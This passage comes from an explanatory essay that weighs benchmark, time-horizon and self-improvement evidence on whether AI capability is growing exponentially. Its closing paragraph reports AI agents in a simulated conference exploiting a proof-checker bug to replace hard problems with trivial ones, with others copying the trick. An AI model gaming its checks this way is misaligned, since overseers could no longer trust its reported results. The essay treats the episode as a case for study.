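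Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasting has little room for improvement but rejects what they infer from that. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure chance. A superintelligence could not win at Candy Land more often than a four-year-old, but nobody would conclude from this that superintelligence is impossible or unimportant. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting.

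### Mathematics with and without known answers

A proof doesn't depend on luck, so superior ability should be easier to see in mathematics than in forecasting. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. The best AI solved about 5% of its hardest part, the research-level Tier 4, when that tier was launched in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It later solved the only problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the best systems.

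FrontierMath's problems come from many branches of mathematics, and few mathematicians could solve problems so far from their own speciality. Astra has therefore probably passed any individual human on this test. It hasn't passed mathematicians as a group, because for each problem, somebody already knew the answer. OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, since it paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems.

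Unsolved problems are a harder test. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems that mathematicians haven't solved. Epoch tested AI on 68 of them, and it solved two within a fixed budget. That rate is far below 97.6%, but mathematicians had solved none of the 68. The comparison favors the AI, because Epoch chose only problems that mathematicians hadn't solved. Some open problems have also had little attention, so solving one doesn't always mean succeeding where many experts failed.

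OpenAI made a much larger claim in September 2026, when it announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues describe OpenAI's result as a proof that this can happen in the forced version of the problem, where an outside force acts on the fluid. They list it as an example of recent AI output but don't assess it.

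On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked every step, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and specialists need time to examine so many papers. For comparison, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving its own Navier–Stokes problem, normally waits two years after publication before considering an award.

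The count of 722 manuscripts is also a poor measure of ability, because a manuscript can contain a major theorem or a small variation on a known one. If specialists accept even a few of the most ambitious results, those will be better evidence than the count.

### Tasks that people still do better

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5%. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

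On 3 September, the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and keeps a record of what has happened. The second harness used features designed by OpenAI to manage this record, which can otherwise grow too long for the model to use well.

The standard harness is the fairer way to compare models because it gives them all the same help. But it seems reasonable to count the second score when asking whether any AI system can learn unfamiliar games as well as people, since people also rely on a memory that sorts and discards what they see. The gap between the two scores shows that much of Astra's trouble was with keeping track of the game and that, unlike people, it still depends on engineers to arrange its memory. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is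 AGI.

Research, unlike a game, has no built-in score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the agents' results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

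Two cases can't establish a general rule, more capable models have appeared since, and the judges might have preferred their own approach to the question. Even so, the pattern fits the mathematics results, where AI does best when someone else has stated the problem exactly and a correct answer is easy to recognise. Researchers have to decide which experiment would settle a question and whether a result is meaningful, and the agents seem to have been much weaker at this than at writing code.

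An error rate that has little effect on short tests can also make a system fail most long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would complete a ten-step task 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. To complete the longer task 90% of the time, it would have to make about a tenth as many errors per step. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but they still need supervision. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully.

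Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted this unevenness. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that AI needn't match people skill by skill before it exceeds them. If she is right, we shouldn't expect a moment when AI equals humans at everything.

### Why tests seldom measure how far ahead a system is

Most tests need an answer key, so they only include problems whose answers somebody already knows. Suppose one AI can solve problems that would take a good mathematician a month, and another can solve problems that would take a century. If the hardest problem on a test takes two weeks, both will get full marks. The scores show that both have passed the level of the test, but not by how much.

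Near-perfect scores are also imprecise. A system that solves 93% of problems of a certain kind has about a 1 in 20 chance of solving all 43 in a random sample, so a perfect score on that sample doesn't rule out a 7% failure rate on similar problems. ARC-AGI-3 is limited in a different way, because a system gets full marks for finishing every game as efficiently as people do and can't score higher by doing better.

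Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key matter more as systems improve. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, even though experts had written and reviewed them. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a flawless system scores 95%, and a system that repeats the testers' mistakes scores higher.

Tests that rely on human judges have a similar weakness. A judge can recognise when work is somewhat better than their own, as editors and teachers do. But if a research result depends on ideas the judge can't follow, the judge may be unable to tell it from a confused one. Nothing suggests this happened in the two cases that Kirgis and colleagues studied, but the problem would grow as the systems being tested became more capable.

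Some tests avoid these problems because nobody needs to be as capable as the system to score it. In a contest such as chess, the result of the game is the score. Forecasts can be compared with what happens, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured what listeners said and did instead of asking experts to rate the arguments. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Genewein and colleagues mention that an OpenAI system found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would let an ordinary user take control of a machine. An engineer can check such a flaw by exploiting it on a test computer, even if people had read the code for years without noticing it.

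But even these tests seldom show how far ahead a system is. A proof is either correct or not, and there is no agreed measure of how hard it was to find. Forecasts and conversations produce numerical scores, but those scores have upper limits. A forecaster can't beat the true odds for long, and a conversation can't persuade someone to donate more than £1 from a £1 bonus.

### Which meanings of "exponentially smarter" the results support

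The results most clearly support a large multiple for speed. In the persuasion experiments, the AI answered in under a second, while debaters needed a minute and a half for a much shorter reply. Telling the Future estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research for a forecast that would take its author a week. That is 80 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour week. This is one person's estimate, and the AI can make mistakes he would avoid, such as missing a web page it can't read.

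Outside board games, the odds of success have risen by much smaller factors. Among people who at first opposed a policy position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's odds of converting an opponent were therefore about two to three times as high as a human's. In forecasting, the evidence so far suggests that AI has close to equal odds against the best people. Both results are far below a thousandfold advantage. Single results can't show whether the length of the tasks that AI can complete is multiplying, because that requires comparing results over several years.

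The remaining meaning is that a system can do what no human could do in any amount of time. The closest examples are in mathematics. Everyone who had tried the two Erdős problems had failed to solve them, and the Navier–Stokes result would be much stronger evidence if specialists confirm it. But if mathematicians can follow a proof, one of them might have found it eventually, in which case the machine's advantage would again be speed.

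## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially

In 2017 Kelly found no evidence that AI was doubling in power at regular intervals, "no matter how you measure it". He thought only the resources people put into AI were growing exponentially. Kurzweil agreed that exponentially growing effort adds capability one level at a time. But he thought AI was only a few levels short of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and kept to his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. Researchers now have nearly a decade more data on both the resources and the results.

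### Growth in the inputs

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how well programs use it.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times |
| Effective compute | About 10 times |

Algorithmic efficiency triples when a new method gets the same result from a third of the computing power. For example, the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. The three factors multiply to 11.25, which the researchers round down to ten. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase ten-billion-fold in ten years.

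Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of these factors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates of its growth, ranging from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. It also reports that the computing needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That averages about 2.5 times a year.

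These efficiency gains don't fit neatly into Kelly's division between inputs and results, because they are themselves a result of research. At a threefold gain each year, the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. But using less computing power for an existing ability doesn't improve that ability. To test Kelly's claim, we need a measure of what the best systems can do.

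### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR's current collection has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed.

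An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, while h and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. With a larger β, success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes.

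A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR also avoids tasks that people could easily divide up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

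| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first five figures come from METR's January update (2026). In March, METR corrected a calculation error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from METR's tests, as quoted by Anthropic.

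From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling roughly every four and a half months. Other estimates vary with the period they cover. In its January update, METR put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since estimated it at about four months.

An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and also better than a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too, so the data can't show how long the growth will last.

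### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because the best models already complete most of them. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and in January only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or more. METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

In March METR (2026) tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depended on such choices. It pretended that the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than its real performance. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to account for surprising failures on easy tasks and could drop more steeply. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on a few of them. (Anthropic said it had not trained the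 model on any of these tasks.)

The estimated task lengths also add uncertainty. About 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length, according to METR's analysis. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

Errors of this size have little effect on the overall trend. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 35% shorter, the doubling time since GPT-4 would be about five months instead of four and a half.

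The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about intelligence. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, while much real work has neither, and AI does worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

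### The same progress as a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several benchmarks, so it can compare models tested on different ones. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful, as with chess ratings.

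According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The rate increased at about the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI also reports that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year. At 15 index points a year, each doubling therefore matches about five points. Suppose a model starts with a one-hour horizon and a score of 145:

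| Time since start | Time horizon | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 145 |
| 4 months | 2 hours | 150 |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 160 |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 175 |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 190 |

The time horizon grows exponentially while the index rises in a straight line, although both columns describe the same progress. To compare the two measures, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes its growth roughly linear too. Cunningham and colleagues do the reverse and define capability as e raised to the power of the index score. On that scale, a gain of 15 points a year multiplies capability by more than three million each year. They chose this definition because it suits their equations, and it doesn't mean that AI becomes three million times smarter every year.

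Cunningham and colleagues calculate from Epoch's data that a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points to the index. If better algorithms help as much as more computing power, tenfold annual growth in effective compute should add about 15 points a year, which is close to the observed rate. The match may be partly luck because the growth of the inputs is so uncertain. Still, the pattern fits Kurzweil's description, in which each multiplication of effort adds one level. But the same tenfold increase multiplies the time horizon by about eight, so whether returns are diminishing depends on which scale is used.

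The time horizon on software tasks has doubled at fairly regular intervals since 2019, so Kelly's claim that no measure of AI performance shows regular doubling is no longer true. He was right that the inputs grow exponentially and that there is no agreed measure of intelligence as a whole. A doubled time horizon doesn't mean that a system has become twice as smart.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

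If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 16 hours in April 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the summer of 2028 and 80,000 hours, about a working lifetime, in the spring of 2030. A system that could complete tasks of that length would be far more capable than any individual person, at least at software. But these dates assume that whatever drives the trend continues, and spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long. If annual spending started at $500 billion and grew 2.5-fold each year, it would exceed $120 trillion after six years, which is roughly the output of the world economy.

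If spending stopped growing but the other two factors kept their pace, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that would add about 10 index points a year instead of 15. The slowdown could be worse, because better algorithms might bring smaller improvements if training runs stopped growing. The researchers cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that efficiency gains so far have been much greater for large models than for small ones.

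### When improvement would feed itself

AI could also speed up progress by doing AI research. More capable systems can find better algorithms, which make the next systems more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because each discovery may also make the next one harder to find. I. J. Good had thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

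Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. If doubling algorithmic efficiency multiplies the rate of further improvement by 2^ε, each doubling takes 2^(1−ε) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes a year and the inputs that people supply, such as researchers and computing power, stay constant.

| ε | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
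|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

When ε is above 1, progress accelerates even if the inputs from people don't grow. The researchers call this self-sustaining acceleration. If ε stayed at 1.5 forever, infinitely many doublings would occur in less than three and a half years. No physical process could do that, so ε would have to fall at some point. The researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

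The value of ε is the sum of two parts. The first is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. Economists have found the equivalent effect to be well below 1 in fields from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. The second part is a new feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research. Its size is the strength of the first of these effects multiplied by the strength of the second. If the first part of ε is 0.4, for example, the loop must add more than 0.6 for ε to exceed 1.

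### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) doubts that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doesn't call this impossible, but he thinks the claim needs very strong evidence because it assumes extraordinary growth. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

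Thorstad says that even exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold. METR's time horizons grow much faster. At one doubling every four months, they would grow a thousandfold in 40 months. Thorstad could reply that a time horizon isn't intelligence, and that a few years of growth don't establish a lasting trend.

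His example of a trend that ended is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to population data, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion. The example shows that a curve can fit past data well and still predict the future badly, but it doesn't show when growth in AI will slow.

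Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. The effort needed to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware's capacity, grew about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Genewein and colleagues accept that AI research will probably get harder too, but they point out that digital researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same budget could run 18 times as many digital researchers after about 15 months. As a reply to Thorstad, this works only for the thinking part of research, because digital researchers still have to run experiments, and larger experiments need more computing power.

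### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product exceeds 1.

The first is the return to research. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year while research effort also tripled, which gives a return of 1. This already allows for research getting harder, since the effort had to keep growing just to maintain the pace. The second quantity is how much one extra index point raises research effort, and the third is 6.5, the number of points by which the index rises for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency. The condition is therefore

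1 × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1,

so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the earlier model made no difference to productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching 15% per point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

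They think 9% is probably too high, because the engineers likely overestimated their gains and engineering is only part of research. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point seems to be rising. If the gain had gone from 1.5-fold to fourfold over just the last five points, it would have averaged about 20% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1. Each point would then need to add only about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. But AI now does so much of the coding that research effort may have grown faster than the researchers assume, which would raise the threshold. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is the best reading of the figures they use, but the figures are too rough to settle the question.

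### What the laboratories report about automation

The AI companies have better data, but they publish little of it, and outsiders can't easily check what they publish. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a short program can contain a better idea than a long one.

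Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This comparison is more relevant than a count of lines of code because it tests judgement, although Anthropic designed it and reported the results itself.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The growth suggests that OpenAI finds AI coding valuable, but it doesn't show how much faster research has become.

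People can badly misjudge their own productivity. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers, who took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date. But the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason to be careful with Anthropic's fourfold figure.

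In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, and a system could be able to build its own successor without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

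Acceleration could also be limited to part of AI development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI made one of them a thousand times more efficient, training would still need about half the original computing power, and the second process would limit further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally better at most other work.

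### Bottlenecks that could stop progress

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, and for each of them something that might counter it.

| Bottleneck | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, data that AI generates, or methods that learn from less data |
| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Income from AI, greater efficiency and new infrastructure |
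| Today's neural networks can't reach AGI | New methods, which AI could help to find |
| Research gets harder | AI researchers that choose better experiments and cost less to run |
| AI can't form new concepts from raw data | Learning by interacting with the world, or large groups of AI systems |
| People can't evaluate superhuman work | Evaluation with help from AI, or goals with measurable results |
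| Governments or companies slow AI down | Commercial and military competition |

The researchers don't know whether any of these would stop progress or just slow it. For the ceiling claim, it matters whether a bottleneck would stop AI near the human level. A shortage of money or energy, or political opposition, could stop it at any level. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects. A halt for such reasons would not be evidence of a limit on how intelligent a machine could become.

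Three of the bottlenecks are related to the human level, and the first is data. AI developers may run out of good human writing to train on later this decade, and a system that learns only by imitating people might never get far beyond them. Simply training models on their own output can make them worse. But AlphaZero surpassed people at chess without using human games, by searching ahead for better moves and then training on the results. The same approach could work wherever a system can evaluate its own answers.

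The second is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They think a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. Nobody can run this experiment as described, because far too little text survives from that time. The example also doesn't clearly show a difference between machines and people, since people needed more than two centuries of observations and experiments to get from Newton to Einstein. If the barrier is real, individual systems might level off near the human level, but the researchers think large groups of them could still go far beyond it.

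The third is evaluation. A system can't improve reliably unless something can tell its good work from its bad, and this becomes harder when the work is better than any person's. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. If developers had rewarded the resulting scores in training, the next system might have become better at exploiting the bug instead of at mathematics. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, which suggests that AI could help with evaluation. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to begin in programming, games and mathematics, where a computer can check most of the work.
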